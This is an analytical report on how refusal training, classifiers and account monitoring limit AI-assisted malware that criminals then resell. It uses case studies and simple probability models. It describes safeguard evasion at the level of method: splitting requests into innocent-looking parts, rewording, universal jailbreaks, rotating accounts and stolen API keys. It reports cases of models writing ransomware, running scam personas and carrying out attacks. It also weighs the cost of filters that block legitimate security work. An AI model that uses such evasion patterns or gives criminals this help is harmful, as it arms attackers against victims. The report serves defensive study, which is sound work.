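# How far refusals and monitoring limit harm when criminals resell what an AI model made

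## How model safeguards and criminal resale work

Companies that develop large language models try to keep criminals from using them. They train the models to refuse harmful requests, filter what users send and what the models write back, and monitor accounts so they can ban people who misuse them. These safeguards apply only while someone is using the model, and the developer can't control what happens to the output afterward. If the model writes working malware, the person who asked for it can sell it to strangers who have never opened an account and so never face a refusal or a ban.

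Criminals traded software long before language models existed, and this trade makes the value of a safeguard harder to judge. Suppose a model refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests. It looks well protected if the one answer it gives helps only the person who asked, but much less so if that answer is a program that several hundred people go on to use.

### What each safeguard works on

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how safeguards staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, work with the teams that fine-tune the model so that it learns to recognise and decline attempts to generate malicious code. The model bases a refusal on the current conversation and does not normally draw on what the same person asked in earlier sessions. Code that encrypts every file on a disk also looks much the same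 whether a backup company or an extortionist has requested it.

Filters are separate classifiers that run alongside the main model. Anthropic builds its filters from Claude models and runs several at once, each for one type of harm. When one fires, the company can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. An input filter scores the request, and an output filter scores the reply. The newer design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) scores the whole exchange and can flag it while the model is still writing. For their comparison, the researchers tuned every system to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. They found that a small classifier could do better, with about a hundredth of the computation, when combined with probes, which are simple detectors attached to the main model's internal signals.

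Those tests used exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Malware is harder to block because security staff handle it as part of their job, so stricter filters also hinder defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, lets security professionals apply for access with fewer blocks, since the classifiers may otherwise interrupt legitimate work such as malware analysis. Anthropic warns that even approved users may encounter model refusals and classifier blocks on work that the programme allows.

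Refusal training and filters are per-query safeguards, which judge one request or conversation at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that showed their limits, in which an Iranian user built phishing pages and spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller pieces, most of which would pass for ordinary web development.

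Usage monitoring addresses that weakness by tracking an account's activity over time to find and ban misuse that single-request checks missed. Anthropic, for example, condenses each interaction into a short summary and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal a pattern across requests that look harmless one by one. Its staff also compare accounts against typical usage, check them against outside threat data and read hacker forums. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads come from partners and public sources as well as from automated detection, and the company bans accounts when investigators confirm misuse.

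Monitoring also has gaps. Many people reach a model through another company's product, and that company decides whether to pass on an identifier for each user. According to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* guidance, these identifiers let the developer pinpoint violations more precisely. Some customers also have agreements under which the developer retains no data. The person using an account may also not be its owner. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call a model, so the activity blended in with the traffic of the keys' rightful owners.

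The larger limit is that a provider can't monitor or control what happens outside its platform. Anthropic stated that it loses visibility into propaganda campaigns once they go live, and then relies on outside research to learn what happened. The same must be true of a program that a user has saved to disk. A ban, which may come well after the program is finished, ends the user's access to the model but doesn't remove the file.

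### Selling a tool and renting out a service

Crimeware is software made for crime and sold, rented or shared among criminals. It belongs to what Europol, in *Organised Crime Online* (2025), called the crime-as-a-service economy, which includes dark-web forums that trade stolen data. People in these markets specialise in tasks such as writing software, finding victims or turning stolen data into money, so they do not need to master each other's work.

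Exploit kits show how little skill the buyer of a criminal tool may need. A kit is a packaged product that breaks into website visitors' devices through known software flaws. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) traces such kits back to at least 2006 and describes how they work. The buyer puts the kit on a web server and steers people to it, often through hacked websites. The kit checks each visitor's browser and operating system, tries a flaw that fits, and, if it succeeds, installs whatever program the buyer has chosen. The buyer has to supply only the visitors and the program, and other traders sell both.

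Kit authors sold licences or rented out servers with the kit installed. A licence had a one-time fee and generally allowed unlimited use, though a few authors tried to limit it to a set period or web address. The Phoenix kit cost $400 for a single domain in November 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole's author offered rentals as well as licences, at prices from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, and handled the hosting and regular updates.

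A buyer who holds a tool's files can keep using them after the author loses interest or goes to prison, but has to handle the upkeep, which means repeatedly rebuilding and updating the tool so that it keeps working. A renter's fee covers the upkeep, but the renter loses the tool when the service stops. Lumma, a program that steals passwords and payment details, is a recent example of a rented tool. Microsoft's *Lumma Stealer* (2025) describes how one group maintained the malware and its central servers, while paying affiliates used an online panel to build their own copies and run their own campaigns. Because the affiliates relied on shared infrastructure, the authorities had something to seize. In May 2025 a court order let Microsoft take down, suspend or block about 2,300 web domains, and the US Department of Justice seized the central command structure.

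Lumma's developer offered the source code as well as the service. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reproduces a price list with service tiers at $250, $500 and $1,000, and the source code at $20,000. The developer evidently wanted a high price for the code because it would let a customer operate independently, perhaps as a competitor.

### The case of GTG-5004

Anthropic gives the people and groups it investigates codes that begin with GTG, for "generative threat group". GTG-5004 is a seller, meaning someone who uses a model to make a harmful tool and passes it on to others. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), this seller was based in the United Kingdom and used Claude to develop, market and distribute ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

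The seller had been active on dark-web forums since at least January 2025; the first sales post in the report dates from the 17th of that month. There were three products:

- the ransomware program itself, for $400
- a full kit with a web console for managing victims, for $800
- a tool for disguising other programs from antivirus software, for $1,200

Some posts only listed products for sale, and others announced a new product with a video demonstration. The seller said the products were for education and research only, but advertised them on criminal forums and offered to disguise customers' programs privately.

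Anthropic's investigators judged that the seller apparently could not have written or fixed the core parts of the malware without Claude's help. They hedged this judgment because they inferred it from the seller's requests for help, and people also ask for help with things they could do slowly by themselves. If the seller really could not write the software, a firm refusal would have kept the product off the market unless another model had supplied it. If the seller was a capable programmer, a refusal would only have caused a delay.

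The seller developed the ransomware in stages by repeatedly prompting Claude, starting with a basic version and later adding delivery and management tools. Each request gave the safeguards another chance to stop the work. Anthropic did not report how many of those requests Claude refused.

Anthropic banned the account and introduced new methods for detecting when someone uploads, modifies or generates malware on its platform. The report gives neither the date of the ban nor the number of sales or victims, so it is unknown how long the seller kept access to Claude after the first offer, or how much harm the ransomware caused. The report does show that a person with little apparent skill got as far as offering ransomware at a stated price on a criminal market.

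The operation appears to have sold its products outright, since its price list gives one price for each, with no rental period or share of the ransoms. Anthropic called it "ransomware-as-a-service", which usually suggests that the operator runs the servers and affiliates rent access. A customer who paid $400 received a program that runs without Claude.

### Copies, and whether they need the model

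To judge how much control a developer keeps over a harmful output, it helps to ask whether another criminal can copy it and whether the copy needs the model again.

| Type of output | Can another criminal copy it? | Does the copy need the model again? | What a ban can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message | Yes, but it suits one victim | Yes, for each new victim | All further messages |
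| A finished program | Yes | No | New versions only |
| A maintained product | Yes | Now and then, for upkeep | Later updates |
| An attack the model itself carries out | No, only the set-up around it | Yes, throughout | The rest of the attack |

The last column applies only if the banned person does not open another account or switch to another model. They could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it.

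Criminals depend most clearly on the developer when they need a new message for each exchange. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps, with Claude writing for over 4,700 invented personas. Over two weeks these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Each new reply required another call to the model, so a ban cut off the supply. Refusals did little, because the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service and no single exchange revealed the money-making scheme. Claude answered in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Some messages can be reused, however. A phishing text that would fool anyone can circulate on a forum for years, much as a finished program can.

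For finished programs, by contrast, the per-query safeguards have to work before the program exists, because the model's developer has no control over it afterwards. GTG-5004's $400 program is an example. In another case from 2025, malware samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service, within two hours of Claude generating the code, which suggests that someone may already have been using them.

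A product that needs regular updates also keeps working after its maker is banned from the model, but it may become less effective over time. GTG-5004's $1,200 disguising tool is probably of this type, since it is worth its price only until antivirus companies learn to recognise what it produces. Models can do the updating, as when a Russian espionage group had Claude rebuild its malware whenever a security product caught it. The effect of a ban then depends on who else can do that work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The client was a state rather than a criminal gang, but a ban works the same way in both cases. The platform ran on local machines with local models, and Anthropic acknowledged that its ban disrupted the design work but did not affect the deployed system.

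When the model itself carries out the attack, the developer's safeguards apply at every stage, from the first scan to the ransom note. In a 2025 case that Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, one criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into networks, choose data to steal and draft the extortion demands. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. A year later, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Other investigators have also found attacks carried out by AI. *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) describes JADEPUFFER, in which a language model ran an attack on cloud servers from start to finish and lost the data it had encrypted.

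Criminals can't resell an attack of this kind, but they can pass on the software that directs the model. Anthropic notes that public agent frameworks already reproduce much of that software. Each new user still needs a capable model, and any safeguards on that model apply to their use of it.

### Which types are common

The fullest count so far comes from Anthropic's enforcement records. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found that 560 accounts (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) for lateral movement, or working through a victim's network after the first break-in.

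So malware development was about ten times as common as lateral movement, the activity closest to a live, model-run attack. These two figures correspond only roughly to the four types. Malware development can yield a finished program or a maintained product, and the study does not separate them. It also does not show how many of the 560 were sellers and how many wanted the malware for themselves. Lateral movement is a rough marker too, because an account counts even if the model only assisted, and a model-run attack can end before it spreads. The groups can also overlap, since the median account used 16 different techniques. The study covers cyber intrusions, so it largely excludes fraud by single messages, as in the dating apps.

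The sample was also selected in two steps. Anthropic had to notice and ban an account, and the account then had to leave enough detail for the researchers to map its techniques. Both steps probably favour people who used the model heavily. The sample is most likely to miss someone who got one usable program in a short session and never came back, and usage monitoring is also least able to catch that person. The 67.3% figure describes well-documented banned accounts at one company and is not an estimate for criminals in general.

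GTG-5004's apparent lack of skill would not have been obvious from the number of techniques it used. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same data, the least skilled users in this group averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Capability development, the category that includes malware writing, became 12% less frequent, while searches for user accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9% more frequent. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are consistent with these changes, since the model executed or coordinated the attack in most of those cyber operations, but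 the company chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical. If the changes are real, a growing share of misuse depends on the model during the crime, so a ban can interrupt it. However, malware development remained by far the more common use over the whole year, and a ban does not affect copies already sold.

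## Turn a refusal rate into the chance that a tool gets made

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down in a set of tests. A model that refuses 99% of requests may prevent less than 99% of the damage, because sellers can keep asking until they have a tool that works, and they pass their tools on. The two percentages would be roughly equal if every request came from a different person who asked once, gave up after a refusal and kept any answer to themselves.

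### One seller

The calculation starts with the attempt success rate, q, the chance that one attempt gets a usable harmful output past the per-query safeguards. An attempt is one full try at obtaining the tool and may take a whole conversation. Some answers get past the safeguards but don't work, so q is usually lower than the share of requests the model fails to refuse.

If every attempt has the same chance q, and the attempts are independent, a seller who makes m attempts fails every time with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

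P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

Suppose a seller makes 200 attempts in a year, or about four a week. If q is 1%, all 200 fail with probability 0.99^200, which is 13%, so the seller has an 87% chance of getting a tool. If better safeguards cut q to 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%. The tenfold cut in q reduces the seller's chance by a factor of a little under five. The chance falls by a smaller factor than q because, at 1%, the seller could expect two successes and needed only one.

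OpenAI now reports some of its safety tests in this form. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model facing n attempts by an automated attacker passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The card also covers a related threat, prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or file hijack an AI agent. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, those figures would correspond to success rates of only about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt.

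### Twenty sellers

Now suppose twenty such sellers each make 200 attempts a year, or 4,000 in all. The example ignores bans, which would cap the number of attempts. The first success takes 1/q attempts on average, and the sellers together make about 333 attempts a month, so the mean wait is 1/(333q) months.

| Attempt success rate (q) | Chance that one seller gets a tool | Average number of sellers with a tool | Chance that at least one of twenty gets a tool | Mean wait for the first tool |
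|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 17.3 | Almost 100% | 0.3 months |
| 0.1% | 18% | 3.6 | 98% | 3 months |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.4 | 33% | 30 months |

Cutting q from 1% to 0.1% greatly lowers each seller's chance of success but barely changes the chance that at least one succeeds. How much harm the cut prevents depends on the market.

In the additive case, each new tool brings its own users and victims, so harm grows with the number of tools. Refusals cut the number of sellers with a tool from about 17 to fewer than 4, a drop of 79%. That prevents most of the harm, though the drop is smaller than the tenfold cut in q.

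In the saturated case, one tool can serve every buyer, so further tools add little harm. Harm depends mostly on when the first tool arrives, and refusals mainly delay it. If that tool stays on sale and does harm at a steady rate, the market spends about 2.9 months of the first year without it, up from 0.3 months. First-year harm falls by about 23%, and second-year harm hardly changes. If tools stop working over time, sellers face a similar wait for each replacement, so refusals prevent more harm.

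Refusals can prevent harm in a saturated market only if it is likely that no attempt in the pool succeeds, which requires a very low q. To keep the chance that a tool gets made in a year under 10%, no more than about one attempt in 38,000 could succeed. A larger pool would require an even lower rate.

Delay still has some value. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, argues in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that safeguards won't stop all misuse but can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same capability. Three months would help a software company that is about to release a patch, but would do much less for victims who never install updates.

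### When attempts are not independent

These figures assume that each attempt is independent and has the same odds. Real attempts violate this assumption in several ways, some of which make the figures too high and others too low.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field. A seller who has a universal jailbreak has a much higher q on every later attempt, and so does anyone they share it with. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one is circulating in a given year, and that 5% of attempts succeed with it and 0.01% without it. The average success rate is still about 1%, but one seller's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts is 22%, compared with 87% under the formula. The chance that at least one of the twenty sellers succeeds is 46%, while the formula gave near certainty.

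So, for a given average q, shared bypasses make the formula overstate the chance that anyone gets a tool. They also cluster the successes, because practically all twenty sellers get a tool in a year with a bypass. But if testers measured q before the bypass came out, the formula understates the chance. They would have found 0.01% and predicted a 2% chance for a seller who is almost sure to succeed with the bypass.

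In 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Two of its four measures are breadth, meaning how many tasks one technique works on, and discoverability, meaning how easily a criminal could obtain it. A public technique gets the top score for discoverability, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets zero.

Differences in skill matter too. If two of the twenty sellers have a q of 1% and the other eighteen have almost no chance, the average is again 0.1% and the chance that somebody succeeds is still close to 98%. But on average, fewer than two sellers end up with a tool, compared with 3.6 when all twenty are equally skilled. So the formula overstates harm in the additive case and is about right in the saturated one.

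Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts raises the risk. Suppose a tool has five parts and the model supplies any one part 40% of the time. If a single refusal forced the seller to start over, only about 1% of attempts (0.4^5) would succeed, and the seller would need about 160 requests on average. A seller who keeps the parts already obtained and asks again only for the missing ones needs an average of 12.5. A test that treats the project as one request would therefore greatly overstate the safeguard's strength.

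Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have measured how much the wording of such parts matters. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), they worked with police and policy experts to write sequences of twelve messages about romance scams, impersonating chief executives, and identity theft. Each sequence had an openly criminal version and an innocent-sounding one that sought the same information. The researchers graded the answers for practical usefulness from 1, a refusal, to 6, a tool that carries out tasks with almost no human direction. Innocent wording raised the average grade by 0.86 points. For identity theft, which had the most technical questions, it raised the average from 1.17, close to complete refusal, to 1.89.

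Both versions were split into the same stages, so the gap reflects the wording, not the splitting. The gap is still relevant to the five-part example, because a model is less likely to refuse a part when nothing in it points to a crime.

Repeating a request helps less than the formula implies if the model refuses for a stable reason. Two hundred rewordings of a plain request for ransomware may be no more likely to succeed than a handful of independent attempts. But models are not fully consistent. Mai and colleagues saw one reasoning model refuse a prompt in one run, citing signs of malicious intent, and answer it with technical details in another.

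A tester who counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success will overstate q, because getting past the safeguards can make the model's work too poor to use. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two techniques for evading filters.

This loss of quality may hinder malware sellers less than people seeking advice, since sellers can run a program, see that it fails and ask for a repair. A faulty answer then means more attempts but doesn't end the project. The quality loss also varies a great deal. The universal jailbreaks found by the UK AI Security Institute extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

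### Current evidence on q

Published tests come close to q without quite measuring it, because each one counts something slightly different.

Mai and colleagues ran 20,088 evaluations on fourteen models, and 88.5% of responses were refusals or offered only generic information, while 5.6% were good enough to use immediately in a crime. Other people had removed the refusal training from two of the models, and 22.5% of their responses were good enough to use immediately. The 5.6% figure includes these two, so the rate for models with their safeguards intact was a little lower.

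Even at 5.6%, someone who made twenty independent attempts would have a 68% chance of getting at least one ready-to-use answer. But most of these answers were not tools, since a working tool would have earned a grade of 5 or 6 and very few responses did. The researchers attributed that limit to the models' abilities, not their safeguards, and the newest models far exceed it. When OpenAI's experts had GPT-6 Astra work on a hardened browser and an operating system, without giving it ideas or direction, it found unknown flaws in both and wrote working exploits for them. Repeating the study on current models would test their safeguards more than their ability.

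The study also used fixed messages and made little effort to defeat the safeguards, both of which would make its rates lower than a determined seller's. Another language model did the grading, and its agreement with human experts on usefulness was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between the experts.

The lowest published rates come from tests of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that outside testers made about 198,000 attempts on its final system over 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. If q for malware were 1 in 198,000, the pool of twenty sellers would have a 2% chance of getting a tool in a year. Because that rate is based on a single finding, the true rate could plausibly be five or six times as high, which would raise the chance to about 11%.

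There are better reasons not to apply this number to malware. The tests covered only weapons of mass destruction, and malware is harder to filter. To count as high-risk, a vulnerability also had to get the model to answer more than five of eight set questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, whereas a seller needs only one good answer. And expert testers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an earlier version of the system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

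Anthropic later published results for cyber misuse when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SC Media, a trade publication, reported that an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns, and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it, succeeded in 5.4% of cases, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. In a public bug bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked on specific tasks.

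The formula gives very different answers for these two results, even though they are for the same model. With q at 5.4%, a seller who made 200 attempts would be almost certain to succeed. With q at two in 100,000, the chance would be 0.4%. The results probably differ because the tests counted different things. A run of up to 400 turns contains many tries, and most of the tasks were simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. A seller's project probably falls between the two tests, since it takes many turns but must end in a program that works on strangers' computers.

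According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's cyber classifiers block a request, it goes to the older Opus 4.8 instead of being refused, so on cyber tasks Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. CyberScoop pointed out that users still have impressive, though not unique, abilities for both attack and defence. A tester who counts every switch as a failed attempt may therefore miss help that the weaker model gives.

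Refusal training has improved as well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Part of this gap may come from how OpenAI builds its tests. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models can be expected to score low. Half the prompts did come from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which is some evidence that the gain extends to unfamiliar attacks. The share that got through is not q, because the tests leave out the classifiers that add protection in production, and a request that gets past a refusal does not necessarily yield a working tool.

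The UK AI Security Institute measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested. For biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Other fields had weaker protection. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, put the effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

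Protection against cyber misuse seems to have improved since then. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. For the later GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, and the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

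Expert hours suit the shared-bypass problem better than a refusal rate because they measure how long it takes to find the technique that raises q for everyone. Going from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a fortyfold increase, but 7 hours is one working day for a skilled person, far less than the three-month wait in the twenty-seller example. Novices would take much longer, according to the institute, and a developer that notices a jailbreak can close it. However, a criminal market needs only one skilled person willing to share, so the delay depends more on the best attacker than on the average one.

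Together, the results leave q for malware uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Anyone using the formula should run it with a high and a low value of q, and state what counts as an attempt for each. The direction of change is clearer, because on the developers' own tests, models released in 2026 let through several times less than their predecessors.

### The cost of refusing more

A developer could lower q by refusing more requests, but would then also block more legitimate security work. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 cyber-related requests is malicious, and a filter stops 99% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 990 malicious ones and about 20,000 legitimate ones. The same problem arises whenever honest users greatly outnumber criminals.

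Asking users what they intend is not much help, because criminals can lie. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. The researchers propose that developers judge a request by its technical content instead, and ask five things about it:

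- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much it could help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such a request

One of their examples shows how the first of these varies with the request. Scanning a private program for common security flaws contributes little to an attack and is routine work for defenders. If the user also asks for code that exploits the flaws, the model would be doing the main technical work of an attack. If the user then asks it to find targets and run the code against them, it would be doing nearly all the work.

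The framework lets each developer decide which requests to refuse. Its strictest sample policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate value to defenders, while the looser ones weigh all five properties. Linder and colleagues note that the benefits of answering build up across many ordinary users, while a small share of attacks causes much of the total harm. Resale increases that imbalance because one answer can equip many attackers. This is a reason to be stricter about finished malware than about advice that helps only the person who asked.

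Anthropic drew roughly that line for Fable 5. It designed its classifiers to block all requests to write, improve or debug malware. They are also meant to block riskier security work, such as penetration testing and exploit development, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The company also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and some harmless ones so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

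The Hacker News (2026) reported that the switch to the weaker model occurs in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions the safeguards disrupt by mistake. But it covers all users, and security professionals must be affected much more than people who use the model for letters or spreadsheets. The weapons classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. The first rate is per session and the second is per query, but the difference is in the expected direction.

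Developers are still adjusting the balance between blocking misuse and allowing legitimate work. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5 but permit some searching for vulnerabilities. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to security. It also set stricter refusal rules for accounts it considers higher risk, which spares other users some of the disruption but depends on identifying the right accounts.

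Judging each request better would not solve this problem. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that experts sometimes disagreed about how to rate the same prompt, and that a framework that rates single prompts can miss an attack split into small pieces. Many of those pieces would look like debugging or routine system administration, which Anthropic's classifiers are meant not to block. If a seller can split the work this way, stricter filters will not lower q much further unless they also block ordinary programming.

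## Work out what usage monitoring and bans add

If filters can't stop every seller, the developer can still limit how many attempts each one makes by monitoring usage and banning sellers, ideally before the model has produced a working tool. The example of twenty sellers with 200 attempts each left out bans, and including them changes the results considerably.

### The race between success and a ban

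The detection rate, d, is the chance that one attempt leads the developer to ban the account. Most attempts settle nothing, because the seller gets no usable tool and nobody notices the misuse. The race ends at the first attempt that yields a tool, triggers a ban, or does both. Each attempt has a probability of q + d − qd of ending it, where subtracting qd avoids counting the attempts that do both twice. The chance that the seller has a tool by then is:

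S = q / (q + d − qd)

If the seller gets the program and is banned on the same attempt, that counts as a success, because the seller already has the program when the ban arrives. With q at 1% and d at 5%, S is 0.01/0.0595, or 17%. The same seller had an 87% chance with 200 attempts and no bans. With bans, the attempts end in either success or a ban after only about 17 on average.

A banned seller may open another account. If each account has the same independent chance S of success, the seller's chance of succeeding at least once with k accounts is 1 − (1 − S)^k, which is 60% for five accounts. The table applies this to the pool of twenty sellers, with d at 5%.

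| Attempt success rate (q) | Limit on each seller | Chance that one seller gets a tool | Average number of sellers with a tool | Chance that at least one of twenty gets a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 attempts, no bans | 87% | 17.3 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | One account | 17% | 3.4 | 97% |
| 1% | Five accounts | 60% | 12.0 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 200 attempts, no bans | 18% | 3.6 | 98% |
| 0.1% | One account | 2% | 0.4 | 33% |
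| 0.1% | Five accounts | 9% | 1.9 | 86% |

In the additive case, bans prevent most of the harm if each seller has only one account, and much less if each has five. The last column matters most in the saturated case, where bans help only if q is already low and accounts are hard to replace. A seller with unlimited free accounts could make all 200 attempts and would have the same 87% chance as before, despite being banned about ten times.

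The formula also gives the average number of accounts a seller uses up per tool, which is 1/S, or roughly 1 + d/q. With d at 5%, that is about 6 accounts when q is 1% and 51 when q is 0.1%. Raising d to 50% with q at 1% also gives about 51. So better filters and better monitoring multiply each other's effect, provided accounts cost the seller something.

### What changes the detection rate

False alarms are a problem for bans as well as for filters, and waiting for more evidence reduces them but delays the bans. Suppose one account in 10,000 is misusing the model, and a detector flags half of those accounts along with one in 1,000 honest ones. Among a million accounts, it flags 50 offenders and about 1,000 honest users. If the developer waits for a second, unrelated sign that appears in 80% of the flagged offenders but only 1% of the flagged honest users, it bans 40 offenders and 10 honest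 users. Most of its bans are then correct, but it misses ten more offenders and gives the other 40 more time to misuse the model.

A mistaken ban also does more damage than a mistaken refusal, which blocks only one request. A ban can take down a company's whole product if the product depends on that account. This is a good reason for human investigators to review cases first, even though review delays the ban.

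Evidence builds up over sessions, so d is probably low for a new account and rises with use. Suppose there is no risk of a ban in the first ten attempts and a 10% risk on each later one. If q is 1%, a seller who stays on one account has an 18% chance of getting a tool, about the same as before. But a seller who drops each account after ten attempts never risks a ban, and using twenty accounts this way brings the chance back to 87%. Some misusers do spread their activity across accounts. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news.

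The developer can respond by recognising the person behind the new account. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to return, so it built detectors based on the operation's behaviour. If such detectors raised d from 5% to 25% on every account after the first, a seller with five accounts would have a 29% chance instead of 60%. One ban can therefore make later ones easier, including bans on other people who work similarly.

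Splitting the work also makes monitoring less effective. In the earlier five-part example, the model supplied each part 40% of the time. Even if every request carries a 5% chance of a ban, the seller has a 57% chance of collecting all five parts on one account. After a ban, the seller keeps the parts already collected and needs a new account only to request the rest.

Investigations can also start with information from outside the platform. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the company found seven through its own detection and investigations. The other two began with tips, one from a project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group and one from OpenAI, which had noticed a previously banned Kenyan operator returning to its platform. In 2025, Anthropic followed up public reporting and information from partners and found many accounts belonging to North Korean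 workers with fraudulent remote jobs.

Crimeware sellers have to advertise, so they also leave traces that outsiders can find. But they usually don't advertise until they have something to sell, so tips from criminal forums do little to prevent a seller's first tool. Those tips can still help the AI developer ban the seller's account before it is used to make a second tool.

### How long a ban takes

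The formula assumes that a ban takes effect immediately. If the seller can make another L attempts between detection and the ban, the chance of getting a tool rises to 1 − (1 − S)(1 − q)^L. With q at 1%, a three-week delay raises it from 17% to 26% for someone who makes four attempts a week, and to 99% for someone who makes twenty a day. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how many attempts the seller can make before the ban, and automation can allow many in a short time.

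Google's 2026 reports give an idea of how fast criminals can work. In one, covered by CyberInsider, a financially motivated criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes another case, in which intruders made more than 500,000 calls to a model in less than eight hours. If an attempt took 100 calls, that would be 5,000 attempts, and a seller would be almost certain to get a tool even at a q of 0.1%.

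Known cases of misuse have lasted much longer than a day. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, stole AI keys from their victims and used one key for roughly three weeks. They used it to break into a French retail chain, and one affiliate used it to continue building an online shop for stolen payment cards. The French-speaking hacktivist tracked as GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month. These figures cover the whole period of misuse, so they do not separate the time before anyone noticed from the time after.

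Published cases are also a poor guide to the typical delay before a ban. A company is more likely to write up a long campaign than an account it closed on the first day, which would make bans look slower than they are. On the other hand, misuse that nobody detects never leads to a ban and never enters the record, which would make bans look faster.

### What a ban does after the first sale

Banning a seller from the model can stop updates, customer support that relies on it, and further products, but it can't stop people from using copies already sold.

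How much harm the ban prevents depends on the market. Suppose a seller would have made six equally harmful tools in a year, and the developer bans the account just after the first. In the additive case, the ban prevents five-sixths of the harm, as long as the seller can't regain access. In the saturated case, the first tool already serves every buyer, so the ban prevents little until that tool needs replacing.

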